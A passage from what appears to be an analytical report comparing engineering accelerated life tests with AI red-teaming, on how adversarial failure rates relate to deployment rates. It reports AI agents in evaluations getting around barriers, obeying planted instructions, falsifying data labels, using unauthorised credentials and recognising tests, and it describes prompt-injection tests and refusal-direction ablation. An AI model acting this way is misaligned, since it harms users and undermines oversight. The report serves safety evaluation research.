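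Hobbs, in *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS*, argues the opposite, that almost everything HALT finds will appear in the field "sooner or later". He recommends fixing weaknesses early, while it is cheap, and cites a Hewlett-Packard finding from the 1990s that a missed opportunity in a similar test typically led to $10 million in field failures. Hobbs sold training in the method and gives no systematic count of which findings later appeared in use. The transformer is a single case, so it can't show how common such false alarms are either. Even if Hobbs is right, "sooner or later" doesn't give a failure rate, and it would also describe the IBM software faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running.

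### New failure modes at high stress

High stress can create new failure modes in quantitative tests too. Escobar and Meeker describe a study in which engineers measured how much light output light-emitting diodes (LEDs) lost at six temperatures and two electric currents. They counted an LED as failed once its output fell to 60% of the initial value. At the harshest combination, 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mode appeared. An initial analysis that included those results gave physically impossible estimates of life at the normal 20°C and 20 milliamps, and the final analysis left them out.

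Something similar happened in tests of insulation for powerful electromagnets. Engineers tested it at five voltage stresses, from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to predict its life at 50. Life followed a regular pattern at the four lower levels but departed from it at the highest, probably because heat built up in the material. If the engineers had tested only at 361 kilovolts per millimetre, they would have recorded plenty of failures but couldn't have known that these departed from the pattern at lower stresses.

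### Two failure modes with different factors

NIST reserves the term "true acceleration" for tests that produce the same failures as normal use, only faster. Each failure mode generally has its own acceleration factor because stress affects each one differently. Suppose the electronic part from the earlier example can fail through corrosion or seal decay, and that these two failure modes are independent and have constant failure rates.

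| Failure mode | Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Failures per million hours at 125°C (test) | Failures per million hours at 55°C (use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 0.7 eV | 78 | 780 | 10 |
| Seal decay | 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 130 | 20 |
| Both together | | about 30 | 910 | 30 |

Corrosion causes 86% of the failures in the test, so engineers might treat it as the only problem, divide all 910 failures by 78, and predict about 12 failures per million hours in use. The true figure is 30, and two-thirds of those failures come from the seal, which looked like a minor problem in the test.

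Engineers with field data could avoid this error by dividing the total test rate by the total field rate, which gives an overall factor of about 30. But that factor depends on the mix of failure modes. If the designers then eliminate corrosion, the test rate drops by 86%, to 130, while the field rate drops by only a third, to 20, so the overall factor falls to 6.5. Still dividing by 30 would predict about 4 failures per million hours, a fifth of the true number. An overall factor from one version of a product can therefore be badly wrong for the next, even if both versions go through the same test.

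If the Arrhenius equation holds, a plot of the logarithm of the reaction rate against the inverse of absolute temperature is a straight line. *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction* (Celina, Gillen and Assink) reviews studies of polymers in which the line curves, and explains the curvature by two competing processes. Thomas describes a study of nylon from parachutes, which researchers aged for up to five and a half years at nine temperatures between 37°C and 138°C. In the cooler tests, the nylon lost strength much faster than the hottest tests would have suggested. The researchers concluded that a prediction from the high-temperature results would overstate the nylon's life "by many orders of magnitude". The straight lines on their plot imply an error of about a hundredfold at 37°C, and more at lower temperatures.

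### Too little evidence near normal use

Tests near normal conditions would reveal such changes, but they produce few failures, which is why engineers use stress. Escobar and Meeker give results for an electronic device meant to run at 10°C. At 80°C, 14 of 15 units failed; at 60°C, 9 of 20; at 40°C, 10 of 100; and at 10°C, none of 30. Most of the information about how the device fails therefore came from temperatures at least 30 degrees above normal. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model, and that there is typically no useful evidence about its accuracy near normal use.

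Two formulas can fit the same test results and still give very different predictions. Escobar and Meeker discuss a test of metal springs in which the analysts wanted to know how many cycles 90% of springs would survive under a small compression. One formula relating a spring's life to how far it was compressed gave 900 million cycles, and another gave 84 million. The first fitted the results better and agreed with the engineers' experience, but the results alone couldn't rule out the second.

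Measuring gradual deterioration can help because engineers don't have to wait for anything to fail. Thomas describes a study of lithium-ion cells in which researchers tracked the rise in electrical resistance and treated a 30% rise as failure. A model fitted to results at 40°C, 47.5°C and 55°C predicted an average life of 12.6 years at the normal 30°C. The researchers also measured cells at 30°C, so they could compare the early part of the predicted curve with real ageing. This is a much better check than most life tests allow, but it covered less than one of the predicted 12.6 years.

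Field data are a more direct check. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world*, analysed replacement records for about 100,000 hard disks. The manufacturers' datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1 to 1.5 million hours, which imply that at most 0.88% of disks fail in a year, but customers commonly replaced 2% to 4% a year, and up to 13% on some systems. The gap shows that published lifetimes can be several times too long. It can't be attributed to stress testing alone, because datasheet figures may also rest on other methods, and customers may replace disks that haven't failed.

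When a manufacturer has both test results and field data for an existing product, it can use them to improve predictions for a new one. In *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, Meeker, Escobar and Hong fit a model that links the two sets of data and apply it to a future product in the same use environment. They illustrate the method with a newly designed product that has two failure modes.

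### How large a factor is credible?

Escobar and Meeker cite a 1991 article by R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 "not unreasonable" but described much larger ones as "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". In an earlier article, Evans argued that engineers need a physical model or empirical evidence to justify an accelerated test, even when they have no other way to get a quick answer.

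By that standard, the factor of 78 in the Arrhenius example is suspect, and many factors used in industry are larger. Swedish nuclear power plants, for example, allow factors of up to 250 when they test the ageing of polymers in cables and seals. For *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies*, Jacobson and Celina (2026) asked specialists in Europe and the Americas about this limit. Many considered it fairly reasonable, but the scientists among them preferred to choose a factor for each material, and the specialists did not agree on a single rule.

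Jacobson and Celina's calculations illustrate why large acceleration factors are risky. If a material's activation energy is 80 kilojoules per mole (about 0.83 eV), surviving either 28 days at 140°C or four years at 80°C implies a life of 50 years at 50°C. The acceleration factor is about 660 for the hotter test and 12.5 for the cooler one. If the activation energy is really 120 kilojoules per mole, the hotter test implies a life of 1,280 years and the cooler one about 180. The same error in activation energy therefore changes the estimated life about 25-fold for the hotter test but less than fourfold for the cooler one. The hotter test is also more likely to involve a different chemical process from the one that occurs in use. At high temperatures, for instance, oxygen can react at a polymer's surface faster than it spreads into the interior, so the inside ages differently from the outside.

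A well-understood mechanism can justify a larger factor because it reduces these uncertainties. Engineers have good reason to trust the formula if they know that one reaction controls the failure all the way from the normal temperature to the test temperature, and they have measured its activation energy. The Swedish rules follow this logic and permit factors above 250 if supporting studies show that the Arrhenius equation holds over the whole temperature range and include an analysis of the oxygen problem.

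The prediction depends on knowing the activation energy of the reaction that causes the failure, though, as well as which reaction it is. Escobar and Meeker consider a fault in the metal layers of an electronic device that runs at 90°C. With an activation energy of 1.2 eV, they calculate that testing at 160°C speeds up the failure by a factor of 491. If the activation energy were 1.1 eV, the factor would be 293.

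### What a valid factor requires

Escobar and Meeker end their review with guidelines for using acceleration models. Together with the advice from Thomas, NIST and the National Research Council, they suggest six conditions:

- The test produces the same failure mode as normal use, through the same mechanism.
- Engineers calculate a separate factor for each important failure mode, unless one mode dominates both in the test and in use. The National Research Council considers accelerated life tests most useful where there is one predominant failure mode that depends on one type of stress. Engineers therefore usually apply them to components and not to whole systems.
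- The stress in the test is one that causes failures in use, and engineers know its normal level. Thomas points out that laboratories often keep the temperature constant, while the real environment may vary a great deal or be unknown.
- Physical theory or long experience with similar products supports the formula that links stress to failure. The support has to cover the gap between the mildest test and normal use, where there may be no data.
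- The tests include several levels of stress, with the lowest as close to normal use as time allows. Engineers also vary their uncertain assumptions to see how much the prediction changes.
- The units in the test represent what customers will receive. Thomas says that nobody can justify this assumption if all the units come from pre-production batches. A small sample can also miss a manufacturing defect that affects only a few units, however much stress the engineers apply.

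## Is there a stable conversion factor between adversarial and production failure rates?

A red-team result would be easy to convert into a deployment failure rate if its acceleration factor stayed the same from one model to the next. Checking this requires test and deployment failure rates for several successive models. Williams and colleagues publish both for four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and nine categories of prohibited content. The test rates come from Challenging Prompts, and the deployment rates, which OpenAI calls production rates, come from ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

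These are chat data, so the failures are text, such as abuse or help with a crime, rather than an agent's actions. The comparison favors the idea of a fixed factor in one respect, because real users typed the Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues treat these prompts as a strong baseline partly for that reason. A contest in which attackers invent their own scenarios would be further from ordinary use.

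### Factors for eight categories

GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of the hate prompts in the test, or 11,700 per 100,000. In production, it wrote hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns. Dividing the test rate by the production rate gives a factor of 1,026. Williams and colleagues report the two rates but don't divide them, so we calculated this factor and those below from their rounded figures.

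| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 1,182 | 1,283 | 798 | 1,234 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 753 | 418 | 339 | 331 | 2.3 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 | 2.8 |
| Self-harm | 911 | 1,309 | 940 | 351 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 51 | 208 | 84 | 182 | 4.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 375 | 926 | 125 | 276 | 7.4 |
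| Hate | 1,026 | 418 | 118 | 146 | 8.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 368 | 691 | 583 | none | |

GPT-5.4 has no usable conversion factor for non-violent wrongdoing because it failed on none of the test prompts but on 11.4 of every 100,000 production turns. No model has a factor for extremism, because all four had no failures on the test, while their production rates were, in order, 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

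No single conversion factor works for all kinds of content, since GPT-5.4's factors range from 61 to 1,234 depending on the category. Within a category, some factors are more stable than others. The factor for violence hardly changed between models. For hate, applying GPT-5's factor to GPT-5.2 would have predicted about 2 failures per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 17.8.

Chance accounts for some of the movement. Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. If they graded one turn per conversation, GPT-5.2's self-harm rate of 5.0 per 100,000 is based on about ten failures, and chance could easily shift it by a third. The production rates for hate are based on more failures (roughly 23, 76 and 36 for the first three models), so chance in the production data can't explain most of that ninefold range. Small failure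 counts may affect the test rates more. If a category had about a hundred prompts, GPT-5.2's 0.9% failure rate for sexual content involving minors would be a single failure.

A conversion factor is useful only if it forecasts better than a simpler method. The simplest is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that a new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. Three upgrades and eight categories give 24 comparisons. By our calculation, keeping the old factor gave a forecast closer to the real rate in 8 of them, and keeping the old rate did so in 16. The factor did relatively well where the production rate changed by at least 1.5 times, which is where developers most need a forecast, but even there it was closer in only five of ten cases, the same as the baseline.

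### A fitted line in place of a fixed factor

Williams and colleagues use a more flexible formula. For each category they fit a line to the logarithms of the two rates,

log q = α log x + β

where x is the failure rate on Challenging Prompts and q is the production rate. They choose α and β to match GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as closely as possible, then put in GPT-5.4's test score to forecast its production rate. If α is 1, the two rates rise and fall in proportion, which amounts to a fixed factor. If α is 0, the test score makes no difference, and the forecast is just an average of past production rates.

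The next table compares these forecasts with the previous and observed rates, all per 100,000 turns. We refit the slopes to the published rates, and the results closely reproduce the researchers' forecasts.

| Category | Slope α | Forecast from the test | Previous rate | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.40 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
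| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Sexual content | −0.96 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 0.16 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Seven of the nine forecasts fell within a factor of about 2.1 of the realised rate. In five categories, however, the slope α lies between 0.14 and 0.43, so doubling the test failure rate would raise the forecast by only 10% to 35%. These low slopes suggest that the forecasts came close mainly because production rates had not changed much and the fitted line stayed near their average, rather than because test failure rates predicted them well.

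In two categories the slope is negative, so more failures on the test lead to a lower forecast. For violent wrongdoing this happened to improve the forecast, because GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the test and better in production. For sexual content it pushed the forecast down to about half the real rate. Each line has two constants fitted to three points, so slopes like these could easily be due to chance.

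Non-violent wrongdoing has the slope nearest to 1, and its forecast was 16 times too low. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test. Zero has no logarithm, so Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count before they fit the line. The forecast then depends on how many prompts the test has, because half a failure in 1,000 prompts is a tenth of the rate of half a failure in 100. With a slope of 0.8, a model with no failures on either test would get a forecast about six times lower from the larger one.

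The previous-rate baseline was within about 2.2 times the realised rate in eight of the nine categories, and it was closer than the fitted line in five. Its worst error was about fivefold, for extremism, where the fitted line was off by a factor of more than 40. The baseline also scores better across all nine categories on the likelihood measure that Williams and colleagues use to compare forecasts. The fitted line even benefited slightly from hindsight, because the researchers found a mistake in their original calculation after seeing GPT-5.4's production results, and correcting it improved the line's forecasts.

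A test could still be useful if it predicted whether a failure would become more or less common, which the previous-rate baseline can't do. Challenging Prompts got the direction right for 16 of 27 changes between successive models, and for 7 of the 13 in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying real conversations with the new model got 12 of those 13 right. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where its score was always zero. Without those three, it got 7 of 10 right, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six.

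### Why the factor drifts

OpenAI built Challenging Prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, which can lower the conversion factor for later models. Suppose an old model and a new one both fail on 20 of every 100,000 production turns, but mostly on different prompts. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model might fail 50% of the time and the new one 5%. The factor would drop from 2,500 to 250, even though both models fail equally often in production.

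Something like this may have happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Test failure rates fell in all eight categories for which we can calculate a factor, while production rates fell in five and rose in three. All eight factors fell, but six of them had risen between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so selection alone can't explain the changes.

Developers also train models to resist the attacks they know about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes tests of prompt injection through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. OpenAI drew those tests from the same data it used for training, and it warns that they don't measure how well a model resists new attacks. The failure rate on the connector test was 35.1% for GPT-5.1, 2.9% for GPT-5.2, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.5. If the conversion factor were fixed, the last result would imply that real injections through connectors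 no longer work on GPT-5.5. For some of its GPT-6 Astra jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data, which makes it possible to see how much of an improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

Each category also contains many ways of failing, and the mix can change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a 13.2% failure rate on the hate prompts, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A fixed conversion factor would have turned this grading error into a forecast that hateful content in production would more than double. A real failure mode that was common in the test but rare in use would also distort the forecast, as corrosion did for the electronic part in the life-testing example.

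A prompt test has no fixed scale like the temperature in an engineering stress test, so the conversion factor can shift when a model's test score does. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing and GPT-5.2 on 7.7%. Seven weeks later, the card for GPT-5.5 listed 1.0% and 0.7% for the same two models. OpenAI notes that it compares against the latest versions of older models and that its evaluations vary somewhat. The production rates can't explain the difference, because Williams and colleagues had measured them on traffic from before February. Dividing the later scores by the same production rates lowers GPT-5.1's factor from 691 to about 42 and GPT-5.2's from 583 to about 53.

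The revision also raises GPT-5.2's factor for hate from 118 to about 410, so part of the ninefold range in the first table may come from one unusual score. GPT-5.4's zero on non-violent wrongdoing, which had looked like a large improvement on 7.7%, becomes a small improvement on 0.7%.

OpenAI replaced an earlier test set with Challenging Prompts because models had begun to pass most of the earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges hate and harassment into one category and advises readers not to compare scores across cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. After each such change, a laboratory has to start collecting conversion factors again.

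Production failure rates can change even when the model and the test stay the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and found that rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those weeks, so changes in users' requests explain only part of the variation.

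### The conditions for a valid acceleration factor

Engineers set six conditions for accelerated life tests, and the one that Challenging Prompts come closest to meeting is that the test produce the same failures as normal use. The prompts come from real conversations, so most of the failures they provoke are kinds that users also encounter. But extremist content, which all four models produced in production, never appeared in the test.

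Engineers also want a separate factor for each important failure mode. Fitting one line per category helps, but OpenAI's categories group outputs by subject rather than cause, and each cause could have its own factor. For example, a model might write hateful text because it misread a fictional setting, followed a user's insistent instructions, or didn't recognise a slur.

In a life test, the stress is measured and its normal level is known. For Challenging Prompts, the stress is difficulty, which OpenAI judges by the failures of earlier models. Nobody has measured the difficulty of an average ChatGPT turn on the same scale. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem with attack success rates that lack a threat model.

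Theory or long experience should support the formula that links stress to failure. The Arrhenius equation has a basis in chemistry and more than a century of use. The straight-line relationship between logarithms is supported by three models, and its slopes range from −0.96 to 0.80.

Engineers test at several levels of stress, with the lowest close to normal use. Challenging Prompts provide one level. OpenAI could add more by sorting prompts by how many earlier models failed on them, then check whether the failure rate falls smoothly as the prompts become more ordinary. A smooth decline would provide a basis for extrapolation, while a sharp drop, like the one in the life of the magnet insulation at the highest voltage, would show OpenAI where not to extrapolate.

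Finally, the system tested should be the one that customers use. OpenAI runs Challenging Prompts without its system-level safeguards, so a change to those safeguards could alter the failure rate that users experience without affecting the test score.

### The case for fitted factors

Fitting a conversion factor still has some value because it produces a number that anyone with production data can check, which most red-team results do not. We know the factor for hate is unreliable only because Williams and colleagues published enough to test it.

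Some conversion factors were fairly stable across the four models. For violence, a test failure rate of 10% implies 8 to 13 failures per 100,000 turns, which is precise enough for most release decisions. For hate, a test failure rate of 5% could mean anywhere from 5 to 42 failures per 100,000 turns, and reporting the whole range would at least make that uncertainty clear. Harassment is in between, with factors of 418, 339 and 331 for the three most recent models. Four models are too few to determine whether the factor for violence is stable or the values are close by chance.

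A laboratory might improve the record by keeping the same prompts and grader, excluding the prompts from training, and rerunning every older model whenever the test had to change. Each release would then add a comparable data point. The test would still become less informative as models stopped failing on it, because two models that both score zero could have production rates as different as 0.1 and 4.6.

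Failure rates on unselected prompts seem to convert more consistently to production rates. OpenAI compared failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with rates in production. The two were close to proportional across categories whose rates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. Individual predictions were still rough, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat users weren't trying to defeat a particular model, and nobody picked their conversations because a model had failed. This is some evidence that the instability comes from adversarial selection rather than from converting between datasets in general. However, the WildChat result compares categories and doesn't follow one category through successive models.

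### Pairs of rates for agents

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra allows a rougher comparison for agents. It reports adversarial tests of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. In the replay, OpenAI counted severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

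| What OpenAI or its partners measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended outcomes in workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| The same, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Trying to get around a barrier | 64% | 19% | 3.4 |
| Obeying improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% | no limit |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | 212 |
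| Severe misbehaviour in replayed Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |

The replay in the last row is a simulation, so its rates are not true deployment failure rates, and they rest on 73 flagged tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. It is closer to real work than the other rows, and it showed severe misbehaviour falling by about half from Sol to Astra. Every adversarial test showed a larger improvement, in one case a hundred times larger. We calculate that the factor between the workplace tests and the replay is about 139 for Sol and 54 for Astra. With the confirmation policy, it is 59 and 48, which looks almost stable. But a developer could not have known beforehand that this was the test to trust, and the workplace tasks involve email, browsing and sales software, while the replayed tasks are all programming. Searching for credentials even became more common in the replay, with more flags for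 Astra than for Sol.

Test recognition may have widened the gap. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, ran the data-label experiment. Across Apollo's six test environments, Astra's reasoning included a mention of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo therefore doesn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment.

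For the previous upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports some evidence from real agent traffic but gives no figures. Severe misbehaviour rose in the replay, and it rose by a similar amount in monitoring of employees' actual use. Results hardly changed on an adversarial test of whether an agent can finish a task without overwriting the user's data, so anyone applying a fixed factor to that test would have expected little change in actual use. However, the test covers only one kind of damage, and OpenAI's examples from real traffic also include invented research results and the use of credentials that the user had not authorised.

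## Can adversarial test results be reweighted to match real use?

A conversion factor divides all of a red team's failures by the same number. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, gives each failure its own weight, which is small if the case is much more common in the test than in real use. The deployment failure rate is again Σ p(x) f(x), where p describes real use and f the chance of failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x), the probability that testers choose demand x, gives

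deployment failure rate = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the testers' own cases, with each failure multiplied by p(x)/q(x). Testers can therefore draw n cases from q and calculate

estimate = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / n

where yᵢ is 1 if the system failed on case i and 0 if it didn't, and the weight wᵢ is p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). A failure on a case that is 1,000 times as common in the test as in use counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, which means that if the testers repeated the exercise many times, their estimates would average out at the true rate, however strongly q favoured difficult cases.

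This holds only if q gives some probability to every case that can fail in real use. If the testers never choose some of these cases, their estimates will on average understate the real failure rate by exactly the amount those cases contribute.

Statisticians call q the proposal distribution. The best proposal would contain only cases that fail, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Constructing it would require already knowing all the failures, but a search for failures can get closer to it than random sampling does.

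### How one failure can dominate the estimate

The hypothetical office agent from the discussion of operational profiles fails about 22 times per 100,000 real tasks. Its red team spends most of its effort on hostile content and sees the agent fail about 12% of tests. The weights below assume that the red team runs 1,000 tests.

| Kind of task | Tests | Weight | Expected failures in the test | Added to the estimate by one failure, per 100,000 tasks |
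|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | 9.89 | 0.001 | 989 |
| Unclear permissions | 300 | 0.033 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Hostile content | 600 | 0.0017 | 120 | 0.17 |

In most such exercises, about 120 hostile tasks fail and no routine ones do. The estimate is then close to 20 per 100,000, slightly below the true rate. In about one exercise in a thousand, a routine task also fails, and the estimate rises to roughly 1,010 per 100,000, or 46 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the small underestimates in all the other exercises, but that helps little when a laboratory runs the exercise only once.

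The effective sample size shows when a few weights dominate:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals the number of cases if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 as a single weight takes over. For the 120 hostile failures, n_eff is 120. Adding one routine failure reduces it to 1.04, so the testers would know that their estimate depended on a single event. If the routine failure doesn't occur, n_eff stays at 120 and they get no warning, even though they can learn almost nothing about a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 100 routine tests.

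The red team's mix of tasks is also inefficient. If stratum k makes up a share p_k of real tasks and q_k of the tests, and the agent fails at rate f_k in that stratum, the variance of the estimate depends mostly on the sum of p_k² f_k / q_k. By our calculation, the 1,000 tests give an estimate about as precise as 2,200 randomly chosen tasks would. The sum is smallest when q_k is proportional to p_k √f_k, which for this agent means about 80% routine tasks, 8% with unclear permissions and the rest hostile. A thousand tests in that mix would be as informative as about 14,600 random tasks. A red team that planned to weight its results would test far more ordinary work than one that only wanted to find bugs.

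### Simulated traffic for automated vehicles

Engineers who test self-driving cars have used importance sampling for about a decade. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so a developer might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car drives as safely as they do. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) describes a faster approach, called Accelerated Evaluation, in which engineers model human driving from large records of ordinary driving, make dangerous behaviour more common in a simulation, and then use importance sampling to "skew back" the results.

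*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied this to drivers who cut in front of an automated car. It estimated that 1,000 simulated miles presented the car with as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) puts the time saved in such studies at two to five orders of magnitude, with the largest savings for the rarest events. It also criticises the earlier proposals as too inflexible to achieve the full saving.

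These studies covered one kind of encounter at a time. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated whole drives in traffic. The surrounding vehicles behave naturally, except that at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each time step has a ratio, the natural probability of the other vehicles' manoeuvres divided by their probability in the test, and the weight of a drive is the product of these ratios. If a driver would naturally cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times and the simulator makes it happen once in ten, a cut-in at that step multiplies the weight by 0.001. The car under test reacts by the same rules in both settings, so the calculation doesn't need the probability of its reactions.

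The researchers could calculate these weights because they had a model of natural traffic, which they built from two University of Michigan programmes' large-scale recordings of ordinary driving. Every tenth of a second, the model assigns a probability to each of 33 manoeuvres for each vehicle.

On 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 310 adversarial drives and 1 in 6.3 million natural ones. The raw rates differed by a factor of about 20,000, but the weighted adversarial rate agreed with the natural rate within the precision of the experiment. That precision was limited because, by our calculation, the 234 million natural drives produced only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily have missed a 25% error.

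The adversarial simulation needed about 91,000 drives to reach a set precision, compared with 190 million for the natural one, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. This factor is only a tenth of the ratio between the crash rates because some crashes had much larger weights than others, so ten adversarial crashes effectively gave as much information as one natural crash. The factor was about 940 for 25-kilometre trips and on the order of 100,000 in tests of a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two tracks, although the track tests used a simplified model of natural driving.

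In one of their training methods, the neural network learned from drives that it had chosen itself. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test environment underestimated the natural crash rate. If the network overlooked a dangerous manoeuvre early on, it never generated the crashes that would have corrected it. The researchers fixed this by training on drives in which the adversarial manoeuvre had a constant probability of 1%. A red team could make the same mistake by specialising in attacks that already work, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that the failures it finds cover those in real use.

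The experiment with simulated drives also doesn't test the traffic model. Both crash rates come from the same model of natural driving, so their agreement shows that the weighting works but wouldn't reveal a mistake in the model, which would affect both equally. Feng, Sun and colleagues varied road layout and moving vehicles but not, for example, weather. They also warn that in most importance-sampling methods the variance grows exponentially with the number of variables. Shuo Feng nonetheless told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could help validate other autonomous systems, such as medical robots.

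### Rare answers from a language model

Unlike drivers, who are limited by roads, people can type anything to a language model. But p is known exactly for the model's own output. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single sampled answer to that fixed query is harmful. The result is f(x) for one demand x and doesn't measure how often people send that query.

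They first showed that testing one answer per query can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small open-weight chat models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always wrote the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A query counts toward the higher figures even if only one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so a user who asks once faces a far lower risk than 74%.

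Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues built a less safe version of each model to use as the proposal. They averaged the model's internal activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a "refusal direction", and partly removing it from the activations makes the model more willing to comply. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

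Long answers can make these weights extreme. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 2.6 over ten tokens and by nearly 14,000 over a hundred. Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. In model switching, the altered model writes only the first few tokens and the original writes the rest, so those later tokens don't change the weight. In mixing, they blend the two models' probabilities at every token, so the blend can still produce any answer the original could. They chose the strength of the alteration, the switching point and the blend by testing combinations on a tenth of the queries.

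As a check, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per query with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and most agreed closely. Importance sampling generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, a much smaller reduction than for cars. With 500 samples it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The check is convincing for moderately rare answers but weaker for the rarest, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one harmful answer at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out queries where those samples contained none. Their estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one query is too small for anyone to check by ordinary sampling.

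For 309 of the queries, Grok-3 wrote 25 slightly reworded versions each, keeping the meaning and without trying to defeat the model. Many of these rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 estimates will tend to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 queries and their worst rewrites 100 times each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the rewrites.

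Angell and colleagues use estimates for many queries to forecast risk on queries they haven't tried, but forecasting risk in real use requires queries that represent it. They call a model of ordinary users' prompts an extremely valuable next step. Their experiments cover only single-turn chat, so they don't show how well the reweighting would work over an agent's much longer runs. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside red teams rarely have for commercial systems.

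### When the proposal fails in different ways

Mixing guarantees that every failure is possible under the proposal, but some may still be too rare to appear in a few hundred samples. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, gives the example of a hypothetical model that calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. An altered version says "numbskull" often but almost never says "buffoon". The comment concerns a different estimation method, but importance sampling has the same weakness. Testers who sampled from the altered model would find many insults and weight them correctly, but would probably report an insult rate of 1 in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million.

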